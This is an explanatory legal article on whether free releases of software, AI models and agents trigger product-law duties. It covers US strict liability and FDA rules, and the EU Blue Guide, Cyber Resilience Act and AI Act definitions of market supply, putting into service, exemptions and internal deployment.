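# Does Giving AI Away Avoid Product Law? Sale and Market-Supply Triggers for Free Models and Agents

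## How product law decides when duties begin

Product law sets out how safe goods must be, what their makers must tell buyers and regulators, and who pays when the goods injure someone. Most of these duties begin with an act such as selling a product, exporting it or putting it to use, rather than with building it. That act is the duty's trigger. Legislators and judges developed most triggers for physical goods, which businesses rarely give away in bulk. Developers of software and artificial intelligence (AI) routinely give their work away, and it is often unclear whether a trigger's wording covers them.

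Suppose one developer charges ten dollars for a program that estimates insulin doses from a photograph of a meal. Another posts the same program on a public code repository, where anyone can download it for free. An error in the program leads two people with diabetes, one using each developer's copy, to inject too much insulin, and both end up in hospital. The two developers owe the same duties under some laws but not others, depending on what triggers the duties in each law.

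### Why duties start at the market

*Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (Traynor, 1963) held that a manufacturer is strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, when an article that "he places on the market" has a defect that injures someone, if he knows that people will use it without checking it for defects. William Greenman's wife had bought him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, in 1955. Two years later, a piece of wood flew out of the lathe and struck him on the forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which argued on appeal that he had complained too late under the law of sales. The Supreme Court of California rejected that argument. Its aim was to move the cost of injuries onto manufacturers and away from people "who are powerless to protect themselves".

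Greenman's wife gave him the Shopsmith, though he later bought the attachments he needed to use it as a lathe. Traynor thought the details of the sales from manufacturer to retailer to wife should not control the result. But because the machine had been sold, the court had no reason to consider a manufacturer who gave every machine away. The ruling therefore helps users who did not buy the product much more than it clarifies how the law treats a developer who charges nothing.

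European legislators designed product law to support inspections as well as to help injured users. The European Commission's *What does it mean 'making available a product on the Union market'?* describes "making available" as a concept that gives every business in the supply chain an active part in keeping non-compliant products off the market. The Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) define the manufacturer, under the EU's general safety law for consumer products, as whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. An importer is responsible for goods from outside the Union. National authorities check what is on the market, warn each other about dangerous products through a shared alert system, and may fine the businesses responsible.

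None of these purposes depends on price itself. A defective lathe does the same damage, and an inspector can test it just as well, whether or not anyone paid for it. Price was a good sign of the other things the law needed, because anyone who sold goods in quantity usually had a name, an address and some income. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a developer can now reach many users without any of these.

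There is still an argument for treating that developer more leniently. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules, published an influential rule on defective products in 1965. Its commentary treats injuries as a cost of production that sellers can insure against. A hobbyist who sells nothing can't raise prices to cover the premium.

### Five kinds of trigger

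Sale is the narrowest trigger. The Institute's 1965 rule, reproduced in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm to User* (2016), begins "One who sells any product". The rule is a model for courts, not a statute. The seller must be in the business of selling such products, but the injured person need not be the buyer. Occasional sellers fall outside the rule, as vLex's *Section 15.22 Generally (the Manufacturing Chain)* (2016) explains for Missouri. Read literally, the rule covers the ten-dollar developer if selling software is that person's business, but not the developer who charged nothing. The Institute's 1998 version, which Open Casebook quotes, is wider because it applies to anyone in the business who "sells or distributes" a defective product.

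Congress used sale as a trigger too. The U.S. Code's *Seizure* section covers adulterated or misbranded (roughly, impure or wrongly labelled) food, drugs and cosmetics that are "held for sale (whether or not the first sale)" after crossing state lines. The phrase "held for sale" mattered in *United States v. Geborde*, the prosecution of a man who gave away a home-made drug.

American food and drug law uses entry into commerce, as well as sale, as a trigger for duties. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* section bans the "introduction or delivery for introduction into interstate commerce" of adulterated or misbranded goods, including medical devices, and that phrase doesn't mention payment. A nearby paragraph covers people who receive such goods and deliver them to others "for pay or otherwise". If a program counts as a medical device, a free download of it that crosses a state line is much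 closer to introduction into commerce than to a sale.

In the European Union, the usual trigger is supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Market Surveillance Regulation, in the version on EUR-Lex (2024), defines making available on the market as any such supply of a product for distribution, consumption or use on the Union market, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Placing on the market is the first such supply. The wording recurs because legislators copy the reference provisions of a 2008 framework into each sectoral law (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). EDANA (2026), the trade association for nonwoven fabrics, gives its members the same test that the EU's AI Act applies to language models. Under EU law, then, whether duties begin for the two insulin programs depends on the setting in which each developer supplied the program, not on the ten dollars.

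Under export control law, duties generally begin when something leaves the country. *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses sensitive exports, defines an export to include an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Giving source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the country also counts. The definition doesn't depend on price or commercial purpose, so both developers export when somebody in Toronto downloads the program. However, separate provisions on published material exclude most freely shared software from the rules.

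The remaining trigger is use, which can impose duties on people who supply nothing. Article 1 of the AI Act, in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, lists "the use of AI systems in the Union" alongside placing them on the market and putting them into service. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that runs the free insulin program on its patients is a deployer if the program is an AI system, even though the hospital paid nothing for it.

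Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the Union, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. Unlike the definition of making available, this definition does not include the words "commercial activity". A company that builds an AI system and runs it only in its own offices can meet this trigger without giving anyone a copy.

### Models, weights, agents and hosted services

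Which trigger fits also depends on what the developer gives away. An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns an input such as a question into a useful output such as an answer. The file does nothing until other software loads and runs it.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar division between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other developers can build it into their own products. An AI system is a complete application that takes in data and generates predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act sets separate duties for each, so a developer who posts only a model may face different rules from one who posts a finished application.

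When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run them on their own hardware. Copies then spread from user to user, and the developer has no practical way to retrieve them. Some open-weight models have an open-source licence, while others have terms that forbid certain uses.

An AI agent is a program that lets a model act. It sends the model a goal, carries out the step the model proposes (opening a file, sending an email, running a command), reports the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. The agent and the model often come from different suppliers. For example, a user can connect OpenClaw, a free agent, to a model that a company charges for.

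With a hosted service, unlike a download, the model stays on the supplier's computers. Users type into a web page or an app and receive only the answers. The supplier can change or switch off the model for everybody at once. Words such as "delivery" and "shipment" fit awkwardly because nobody receives a copy of the model.

The EU's consumer safety rules cover products but not services, though they do cover products that consumers receive in the course of a service, such as a rented bicycle or a machine in a gym. A chatbot on a website could be described as either a product or a service. The European Commission's guidelines count apps and software as products and give chatbots as an example, which suggests that the Commission would at least start from the view that a chatbot is a product.

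### No price, open licence, no commercial purpose

People call a release "free" for three separate reasons: users pay no money for it, it has an open-source licence, or it has no commercial purpose. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, takes the test for an open-source licence from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Under that test, users must be able to access, use, modify and redistribute the software or model freely, though the licence may require them to credit the original provider. Whether a release has a commercial purpose depends on the circumstances in which it is made, and can't be determined from its price or licence alone.

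Any of the three can be present without the others:

| Release | Does the user pay? | Open-source licence? | Commercial purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company offers a chatbot app and earns from advertising | No | No | Yes |
| A company posts a model and sells support for it | No | Yes | Yes |
| A student posts a hobby project under an open licence | No | Yes | No |
| A student posts the same project with no licence | No | No | No |
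| A neighbour sells a used household robot | Yes | No | No |

The EU's general product safety rules don't cover purely consumer-to-consumer deals, such as buying a neighbour's robot, even though money changes hands. People tend to overlook this case. At the other end is the company that gives away its code and earns money from something related, as comma.ai does by selling the device that runs its free driver-assistance software.

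A developer can also lose the Act's open-source exemptions by making money from an AI component, even if its licence meets every open-source requirement. Osborne points to a recital under which AI components should not benefit from these exemptions if they carry a price or their provider otherwise monetises them. Monetisation means earning from a product by any route, including paid support and users' personal data. Posting a component in an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation.

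### The order of questions

A licence matters only once some law applies and some act has triggered it, so arguments about free software that begin with the licence, as they often do, start too late. The questions below are ordered so that the answer to one can make the rest unnecessary, and every later example follows the same order.

1. **Which law covers this kind of thing?** The insulin program might be a medical device, a consumer product and an AI system at once. Each label brings in a different law, and a developer who escapes one of them may still fall under another.
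2. **What act triggers the duty?** The answer is in the wording of the particular law. "Sells", "introduction into interstate commerce" and "making available on the market" are different acts, and one statute may use several.
3. **Is this release that act?** Here the facts count: who posted the program, in what setting, for users in which country, and whether anyone received a copy.
4. **Does an exemption apply?** An open-source licence usually matters at this point, and so does publication under export control.
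5. **Who else in the chain carries the duty?** Importers, distributors, deployers and developers who build on the release may have duties whether or not its author does.

Developers sometimes treat these steps as one. In an online discussion hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, one participant argued that commercial activity is necessary but not sufficient for placing a digital product on the market. On that reading, a freelancer's easiest defence is to show that someone else supplied the product first, which avoids any argument about whether the work was a hobby. This is one developer's opinion, but it fits the definitions, since only the first supply on the Union market counts as placing.

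The chain matters most when the person who releases a program for free has no legal duties. Suppose that a student posts the insulin program as a hobby, and a clinic builds it into an app that it sells to patients in the EU under its own name. The clinic has made a commercial supply, whether or not the student has. If the program contains an AI model, the clinic is also a downstream provider under the AI Act, meaning anyone who provides an AI system with a model built into it, whether they or someone else made the model.

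## When a free supply counts as commercial activity in EU product law

The clinic in that example is plainly a commercial supplier, but the student is harder to classify because EU product law has no general exemption for free goods. Regulation 765/2008, part of the EU's 2008 overhaul of its product rules, provides the standard definition of "making available on the market", which expressly includes supply "free of charge". The General Product Safety Regulation (Regulation 2023/988), which covers most consumer products, repeats that definition.

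A developer who gives software away therefore has to argue that the supply is not a commercial activity, and a price is only one piece of evidence that it is. Whether a business that passes the software on has duties depends on the same question, because the Commission's notice on the consumer rules, on EUR-Lex, defines a distributor as anyone other than the manufacturer or importer who makes a product available on the market.

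### The Blue Guide test

Neither regulation defines "commercial activity". Companies and national authorities usually turn to the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a handbook that is not legally binding. It describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Whoever applies the test must judge each case by the regularity of the supplies, the characteristics of the product, the intentions of the supplier and any other relevant facts.

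Regularity is the easiest factor to apply to physical goods. Someone who gives away forty home-made lamps a month, rather than a single lamp, is running something like a business. Regularity is harder to judge for software, because a student who uploads a program once may supply ten thousand people, and it isn't obvious whether to count the upload or the downloads. Counting uploads seems closer to the purpose of the test, since the number of downloads depends mostly on what strangers do.

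A product's characteristics can show whom the supplier intended it for. A polished agent with an administrator's console, a service agreement and settings for hospital networks looks like a business product even though it is free, while a rough script with a page of notes looks like a hobby project.

A company's intentions matter most when it gives a product away. A company that releases a free app to win customers for its paid products acts in a business-related context, even if the app earns nothing. Suppliers rarely state their intentions, so an authority would have to infer them from advertising, terms of use and the rest of the supplier's business.

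Under the Blue Guide, a non-profit organisation can carry out commercial activities if it operates in a business-related context, so a charity that supplies software to hospitals every month can't rely on its charitable purpose alone to show that the supply is non-commercial. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists should in principle not be considered commercial. The words "occasional" and "in principle" leave room for argument about a hobby project with weekly releases and a large following.

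According to *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, the Commission also used the 2022 edition to drop earlier guidance that sales between consumers were generally not commercial. Cooley thought the deletion gave more room to argue that goods on online marketplaces are on the market even when one consumer supplies another. The general product safety rules still exclude purely consumer-to-consumer deals, so the change matters more under other product laws.

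### The Cyber Resilience Act's version for software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, applies the same definition to software in far more detail. It covers hardware and software whose expected use includes a data connection to a device or network, including nearly every AI agent. Manufacturers must assess and document security risks, and must fix vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, fines for manufacturers reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

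Some AI releases fall outside the Act whether or not they are supplied commercially. The Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulations, so it would not apply to the insulin program if that program is a medical device. It also defines software as computer code, which describes an agent better than a bare file of weights. Users must also receive something to run for the Act to apply. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026, explains that software running only on the supplier's machines regularly falls outside the Act. A chatbot on a web page is therefore unlikely to be covered, but if a phone app depends on its manufacturer's own remotely hosted model, that remote processing is part of the product.

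Recitals 15 to 18 explain what commercial activity means here. In recital 15, the European Union lists signs that a supply "might" be commercial:

- charging a price for the product
- charging for technical support beyond the recovery of actual costs
- intending to monetise the product, for example by using it as a platform for other paid services
- requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability
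- accepting donations that exceed the cost of designing, developing and providing the product

The recital adds that accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not a commercial activity. Recital 16 protects suppliers, such as some public bodies, that provide a product as part of a service and charge only the service's running costs. Recital 17 explains that open-source software is treated differently because it contributes to research and innovation and is developed in unusual ways.

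Under Recital 18, supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if its manufacturer doesn't monetise it. How the developers financed the work doesn't change this, and neither do regular releases alone. The Blue Guide's regularity factor therefore matters much less for open-source authors.

That rule addressed a concern, described in OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Takes a Leap Forward* (2023), that authorities would read "commercial" in the 2022 proposal broadly enough to cover all publishing of source code. Berthub.eu's *EU CRA* calls the concern justified and welcomes the "not monetised" wording as one of the big clarifications in the final compromise.

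Software qualifies under this rule only if it has an open-source licence and its source code is openly shared. Orrick explains that code available only to paying customers or a limited group does not qualify, even under an open-source licence. A model whose licence forbids certain uses would probably not qualify either. Under this Act, a licence can therefore help decide whether a release is commercial, before any question of exemptions arises. A developer who posts a program with no licence must instead rely on recital 15 and the Blue Guide.

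### What counts as monetisation

Charging for open-source software, or for some of its features, places it on the market. Many companies also publish a free "community" edition that is almost identical to the paid one. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, issued in March 2026, treats the two editions as separate products, and Orrick reports that the final guidance does the same. The company is a manufacturer for the paid edition only, even though both editions may contain the same bug. If an individual publishes both, the free edition falls outside the Act altogether.

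Selling services through a free copy is treated differently from using the same code in a separate paid product. In the Commission's draft, a free, open-source app for private internet connections counts as placed on the market because its publisher sells access to extra servers through it. However, a company that publishes a free library of interface code and also builds it into a product it sells has not placed the library on the market. By analogy, a free agent with a button for buying its publisher's hosted model resembles the app, while a free agent toolkit that its publisher merely uses inside a paid product resembles the library.

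Recital 18 has a special rule for open-source components meant for other manufacturers' products, such as the library in the example. Such a component counts as available on the market only if its original manufacturer monetises it. Manufacturers who build the component into their products must use due diligence, for example by checking its record of security updates or testing it themselves. If they find a vulnerability, they must tell whoever maintains the component and, where appropriate, share the fix.

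The Commission's draft guidance is more lenient on support and donations than the recitals. Recital 15 lists paid support as a possible sign of commercial activity unless the price only recovers costs. Under the guidance, the test is instead whether users must pay to get the software. A developer who lets everyone download a tool and sells training separately has not placed the tool on the market, even if the training makes a profit. The draft is more lenient still with individuals. Even when they bundle support with access to the software, they can charge enough to cover their actual costs, including "reasonable living expenses", without making the supply commercial.

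Recital 15 also mentions donations above cost as a possible sign of commercial activity, but Orrick reports that under the final guidance a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even when donations exceed costs. This changes when a donation works as a price. In one of the draft's examples, a publisher places software on the market by posting the source code for everyone but reserving ready-to-run copies, regular updates and guaranteed security fixes for donors.

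This Act also treats non-profits more favourably than the Blue Guide does. Recital 18 protects open-source development by a non-profit that is set up so that all earnings after costs go to non-profit objectives. The draft applies this protection to a non-profit's browser that earns money from search engine partnerships. A company that supplied the same browser under the same contracts would count as its manufacturer.

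These readings are not binding. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) state that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret EU law. A developer who relies on the lenient position on support or donations is relying on the Commission's view of recitals that, if anything, slightly support the opposite reading.

### Open-source software stewards

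Much of the free software that businesses depend on is not on the market in the legal sense. Legislators wanted someone to be responsible for the security of at least some of it, so they created a new category, the open-source software steward. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, rather than an individual. It systematically supports the development of particular open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability, but is not their manufacturer.

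Stewards must write down and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products, and hand over that policy on request. They may not put the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, on the software they support.

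Stewards' reporting duties depend on what they do for a project. Under the European Commission's draft, a foundation that only manages a project's brand and organises events has no duty to report. One that runs the project's servers must report severe security incidents affecting them. One that also lends engineers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, once it learns of them. The Commission confirms that stewards face no administrative fines for breaking any of these rules.

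A company does not have a manufacturer's duties for its community edition, but it has the lighter duties of a steward if it meets the definition. A large company could therefore publish a widely used free agent and owe little more than a security policy, cooperation and some reporting, as long as it earned nothing through the agent itself.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Only a small part of the Act currently binds people who release software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of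 the 72-hour notification for an incident. These duties also cover products that were on the market before the Act's main requirements begin.

Those requirements, including security by design, documentation and the support period, start on 11 December 2027. The steward's duties under Article 24 appear to start then too, including the parts of Article 14 reporting that it extends to stewards, although Article 14 itself already applies. Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the list of provisions that apply early, and Article 24 is not on it. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, a law firm's copy of the article, also gives 11 December 2027.

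The date of first supply will matter more for commercial software than for hardware. The Commission's FAQs count each router separately, so a manufacturer can't put new units of an old, non-compliant design on the market after the deadline. With software, as Orrick describes the guidance, only the first upload of a version places it on the market. On that reading, a version that a company first posted in November 2027 would not have to meet the main requirements, even if people were still downloading it in 2029, unless someone substantially modified it.

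### Three free releases

Suppose there are three releases of AI software that runs on the user's own device and connects to the internet, and none is a medical device. The Cyber Resilience Act covers this kind of product, and it applies to each release if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

**A student's one-off upload.** A student writes an agent that sorts email and posts it on a public repository under an open-source licence. She charges nothing and earns nothing from it, so recital 18 takes her supply outside commercial activity and she needs no exemption. A donation link wouldn't change that. The Commission's draft gives a similar example, in which an individual who maintains a free library and collects donations has no obligations under the Act. A company that builds her agent into its own product must use due diligence. If she had forgotten to add a licence, she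 would have to argue that she was a hobbyist making an occasional supply, which should succeed on these facts but is less certain.

Suppose a non-profit foundation publishes a toolkit for building agents. Companies pay it membership fees, lend it engineers and use the toolkit in products they sell. The foundation has not placed the toolkit on the market, because corporate funding doesn't make the supply commercial and the foundation's own earnings go to non-profit objectives. It is the toolkit's steward. Since engineers work on the toolkit within the foundation, it will probably have to report exploited vulnerabilities from December 2027. The sponsors are not responsible for the toolkit's compliance, though each must check the toolkit before building it into a product. The foundation's position would be weaker if its rules let surplus money go back to the members.

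**A company's free app that collects user data.** A company offers a free AI fitness coach and requires every user to let it process personal data for targeted advertising. The draft guidance gives a nearly identical example, a fitness tracker, and concludes that the app is on the market even if it is open-source. The company is a manufacturer, so the reporting duties already apply to it. An app store that supplies the app commercially may be a distributor. The result would probably be the same if the company dropped the advertising and instead required users to let it train its next model on their conversations, because recital 15 excuses only processing that improves security, compatibility or interoperability, and better answers are none of these. If users could refuse and still use the app, the data processing would no longer be a sign of commercial activity in this way, but a court could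 still find other signs.

### Uncertainty for volunteers

Critics of a case-by-case test object that volunteers can't know in advance whether they have legal duties. Someone who maintains a popular program in the evenings can't pay a lawyer to weigh regularity, characteristics and intentions, as a company can, and may find it safer to stop publishing. The Commission's draft guidance needed 21 worked examples to explain open-source software alone, and some of them depend on an "overall assessment of the circumstances". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* lists steward status among the concerns that the Commission did not resolve in the final version.

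The Linux Foundation's *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness Report* (2026), based on 843 respondents and a security analysis of more than 12,000 open-source projects, found that awareness of the Act had stagnated. That is a problem for compliance, but it is weak evidence that the test itself is complicated, since people can be just as unaware of a simple rule.

The reply to the critics is that suppliers could easily exploit a bright-line rule. If a price of zero always made a supply non-commercial, a company could give away its app and earn its revenue from advertising. If donations never counted, a publisher could provide security fixes only to donors and call their payments gifts. Exempting every non-profit would encourage companies to release their products through foundations they control. The open-ended parts of the test let an authority treat such arrangements as commercial.

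Both sides have a point, and the Cyber Resilience Act's compromise between them seems sensible. An individual who publishes open-source software without taking money for it now has an almost clear-cut rule, while the flexible part of the test applies mainly to people who earn something. But the Act's recital 18 applies only "for the purposes of this Regulation", so under the general product safety rules the same volunteer can rely only on the Blue Guide's sentence about occasional supplies.

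## Whether a free model or agent is on the market under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives an unpaid open-source developer less certainty than the Cyber Resilience Act does. Under both laws, market supply must be commercial, but only the Cyber Resilience Act states, in recital 18, that unmonetised open-source supply isn't commercial. The AI Act also has a second trigger for providers, putting into service, which doesn't mention commerce.

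### Different triggers for models and systems

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as legislators amended it in July 2026. Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. For a system, putting it into service under that name or trademark also qualifies. The definition applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so a person or body can be a provider without charging for the model or system.

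Articles 3(9) to 3(11) define placing on the market, making available on the market and putting into service. As in other EU product laws, placing on the market requires supply in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service applies only to systems, and the first use must be for the system's intended purpose.

For a developer who gives away a general-purpose model, the main question is therefore whether the first supply in the Union was commercial. If it wasn't, the developer is not a provider and owes none of the Act's duties for models, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. An agent is normally an AI system, so for its developer it also matters whether anyone has put it into service.

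A single release can trigger the duties for both AI models and AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and then makes the system available on the market or puts it into service, has also placed the model on the market. A developer whose agent only connects to another company's model is responsible only for the agent.

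### The first upload to a public repository

Paragraph 53 of the guidelines gives nine examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market. One is the first upload to a "public catalogue, hub, or repository" for direct download. Another is a chatbot on a web page, so a free hosted chatbot can count as placing a model on the market even though the Cyber Resilience Act would probably not cover it.

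The provider is the person who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository. If several people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. A volunteer who agrees to coordinate a collaborative model could therefore take on more legal responsibility than the people who trained it.

Read alone, the upload example covers hobbyists as well as companies, because it doesn't specify who uploads the model or why. But paragraph 54 calls for interpreting all nine examples case by case, in line with the Blue Guide and the Act's own definitions, and under the Blue Guide a hobbyist's occasional supplies are in principle not commercial.

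The better reading of the two paragraphs is that uploading a model is one way to supply it, while commercial activity remains a separate condition. The guidelines' examples build on recital 97, which lists ways of placing a model on the market, and guidelines can't remove a condition from a regulation. The European Commission could instead presume that a public upload is commercial unless the uploader shows otherwise, which would suit a regulator that can see the upload but not the motive. The Commission accepts that the guidelines are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer may have to argue this with the Commission before reaching a court.

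Few individuals will need to make it. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for recent data-centre hardware, would need about eight years to reach that figure. The criterion is only indicative. A model that exceeds the compute threshold but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold may be.

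The tension matters more to universities, research non-profits and volunteer groups with donated computing time. The European Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the threshold after a public consultation. Non-commercial groups had trained several of its earlier reference models purely for research, using fewer than 10^23 operations, and the Commission judged these models "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". This suggests that the Commission did not set out to regulate such groups. However, it protected them by raising the threshold rather than exempting non-commercial work, so the footnote gives no direct help to a university that trains a model with 10^24 operations.

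### Putting into service without commercial activity

Suppose the student who wrote the email-sorting agent gives it to a local accounting firm as a favour instead of posting it publicly. She has not placed it on the market, because the supply wasn't commercial. She may still be its provider if she has put it into service.

Read literally, Article 3(11) lets someone put an AI system into service without any commercial activity. It omits the words "in the course of a commercial activity", which appear in the definition just before it, Article 3(10). Both definitions use the word "supply", and if that word meant commercial supply on its own, the extra words in Article 3(10) would be redundant. Public authorities can also be providers under Article 3(3). An authority that builds a system to assess benefit claims and runs it in its own offices is an obvious candidate for regulation, even though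 it isn't trading.

The opposing reading relies on the Act being product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls it "product legislation" in an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). On this reading, "putting into service" closes a loophole for businesses that bypass the market, for example by delivering a custom-built system to one customer, and does not concern systems that are given away.

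The literal reading also produces strange results. A student who offers her agent to everyone might have no obligations, while one who emails it to a single firm becomes a provider. A hobbyist who builds an agent and runs it at home has arguably put it into service for "own use". Article 2(10) doesn't clearly exempt him, because it removes the obligations that private individuals would have as deployers, not as providers.

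Even so, the literal reading seems stronger for direct gifts to businesses. A home hobbyist is probably not a provider in any case, because a provider must put the system into service "under its own name or trademark", and someone tinkering alone hardly does that. For developers, the safer assumption is that giving an agent to a business can make them a provider. The consequences depend on what the agent does. The Act's heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, and an open-source licence takes some other systems outside the Act.

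The recipient's purpose also matters, because people who use an agent only for personal purposes are not deployers. If the student gives her agent to a flatmate who uses it to sort private mail, she has not put it into service by supplying it to a deployer. She may have done so if the flatmate runs an accounting business and uses the agent on clients' messages.

It is less clear whether a download from a public repository is a supply "directly to the deployer". The user gets the agent without going through a reseller, but the developer doesn't know who is downloading it and hasn't chosen to supply anyone in particular. If every business download counted, the hobbyist exception would mean little for agents, since almost any popular project has some business users. That is a good reason to limit "directly" to supplies to a known recipient. The agent must also have an intended purpose, which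 the provider sets through instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. A bare script with no stated use therefore fits the definition poorly.

The gap in wording affects models differently, because nobody can put a bare model into service under Article 3(11). A non-profit that gives a hospital the weights of its general-purpose model, outside any commercial activity, is not the model's provider. If it adds a chat window, it has probably supplied an AI system. On the literal reading, it has put that system into service, and recital 97 then treats the model inside as placed on the market. The non-profit could therefore have the duties that apply to providers of AI systems and those that apply to providers of general-purpose models.

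### The research exemption and publication

The Act has two main exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, except testing in real-world conditions.

Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that publishing research work may end both of the Act's research exemptions. Article 2(6) mentions putting into service but not placing on the market, so they conclude that it doesn't protect a researcher who makes a system available to the public. Article 2(8) expressly applies only until the work reaches the market. The leading machine learning conferences encourage authors to post code and models with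 their papers. Researchers who do so could face the same documentation duties as large companies, without the staff or budget to meet them. Even a demonstration on a website can count as an AI system.

The argument depends on publication being a commercial activity, and Wernick and Meding acknowledge that the meaning of "commercial activity" is uncertain. A university group that posts a model alongside a paper, with no company planning to use it, has a good case that it has placed nothing on the market. It would then have no provider duties for the model and would need no exemption. A company's research laboratory would find that harder to argue, because its publications attract customers and staff. The case is harder still for joint projects, because work that also serves a partner's product plans does not have research as its sole purpose.

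Publishing an agent is riskier for a researcher than publishing a bare model, because the agent might also be put into service. Suppose a university posts an agent that screens job applications and then installs it for a local employer. Even if the posting is non-commercial, the installation supplies the agent directly to a deployer for a purpose other than research.

### Excluding the EU market

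The Act applies to providers wherever they are established, so a developer in Toronto who supplies the EU can have duties under it. The guidelines let such a developer avoid responsibility for a model in some cases by keeping it out of the EU. Paragraphs 58 and 59 describe a developer who supplies a model to another company outside the EU, which then builds it into a system that it markets in the EU. The model then counts as placed on the EU market, and its original developer is normally the provider.

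But if the developer has excluded distribution and use on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside systems intended for that market, the company that brings a system containing the model to the Union becomes the provider of the model as well. That company would have to summarise the model's training content, which may be impossible without the original developer's help.

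It is doubtful whether a line in a licence would do the same for a free public release. The European Commission assumes in these paragraphs that the first supply was outside the Union, but people in the EU can download the release from an open web page. Blocking downloads from the EU as well would make the exclusion much more convincing. A territorial ban would probably also stop the licence from counting as open-source under the Act, so a developer whose exclusion failed would lose the open-source exemptions too.

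### A developer's own use

Keeping a model in-house doesn't always avoid the Act either. The last example in paragraph 53 is a model that a company uses only for internal processes, where those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the Union. On this view, a bank that trains its own general-purpose model and uses it to assess loan applications would be a provider, even though nobody outside the bank receives a copy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point. This reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(10), which requires a "supply", and a bank could reasonably argue against it.

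Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from an AI safety organisation, sets out four readings that could bring a developer's internal use within the Act:

1. The developer puts a system into service by making it available for its own use in the Union.
2. The developer places a system on the market by making it available for use in a business context, including its own business.
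3. A developer in the Union, or the Union-based staff of a foreign developer, uses the system and is therefore a deployer.
4. A foreign developer runs the system abroad but makes its output available in the Union, for example to staff in Dublin.

The first has the clearest support, because the definition includes "own use". The second has the same difficulty as the bank example, because a company that keeps a system to itself has not obviously supplied it to anybody. The third leads only to a deployer's duties. The fourth can apply even if the developer keeps its computers outside the Union, but only if staff in the Union use the system's output.

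Apollo Research also considers the objection that only systems can be put into service, so a developer that uses a bare model internally triggers no obligations. Apollo replies that developers normally build a model into a system before using it for serious work, and recital 97 then applies. Another objection is that internal use is research. Apollo reads Article 2(6) narrowly and draws on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research under controlled conditions from work aimed at developing a product. Under that distinction, an AI company that uses an unreleased agent to write code for its next commercial model would be doing product development. Apollo still considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly mentions internal use.

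### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

Many free models are modified versions of other free models, often made by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data. The European Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original.

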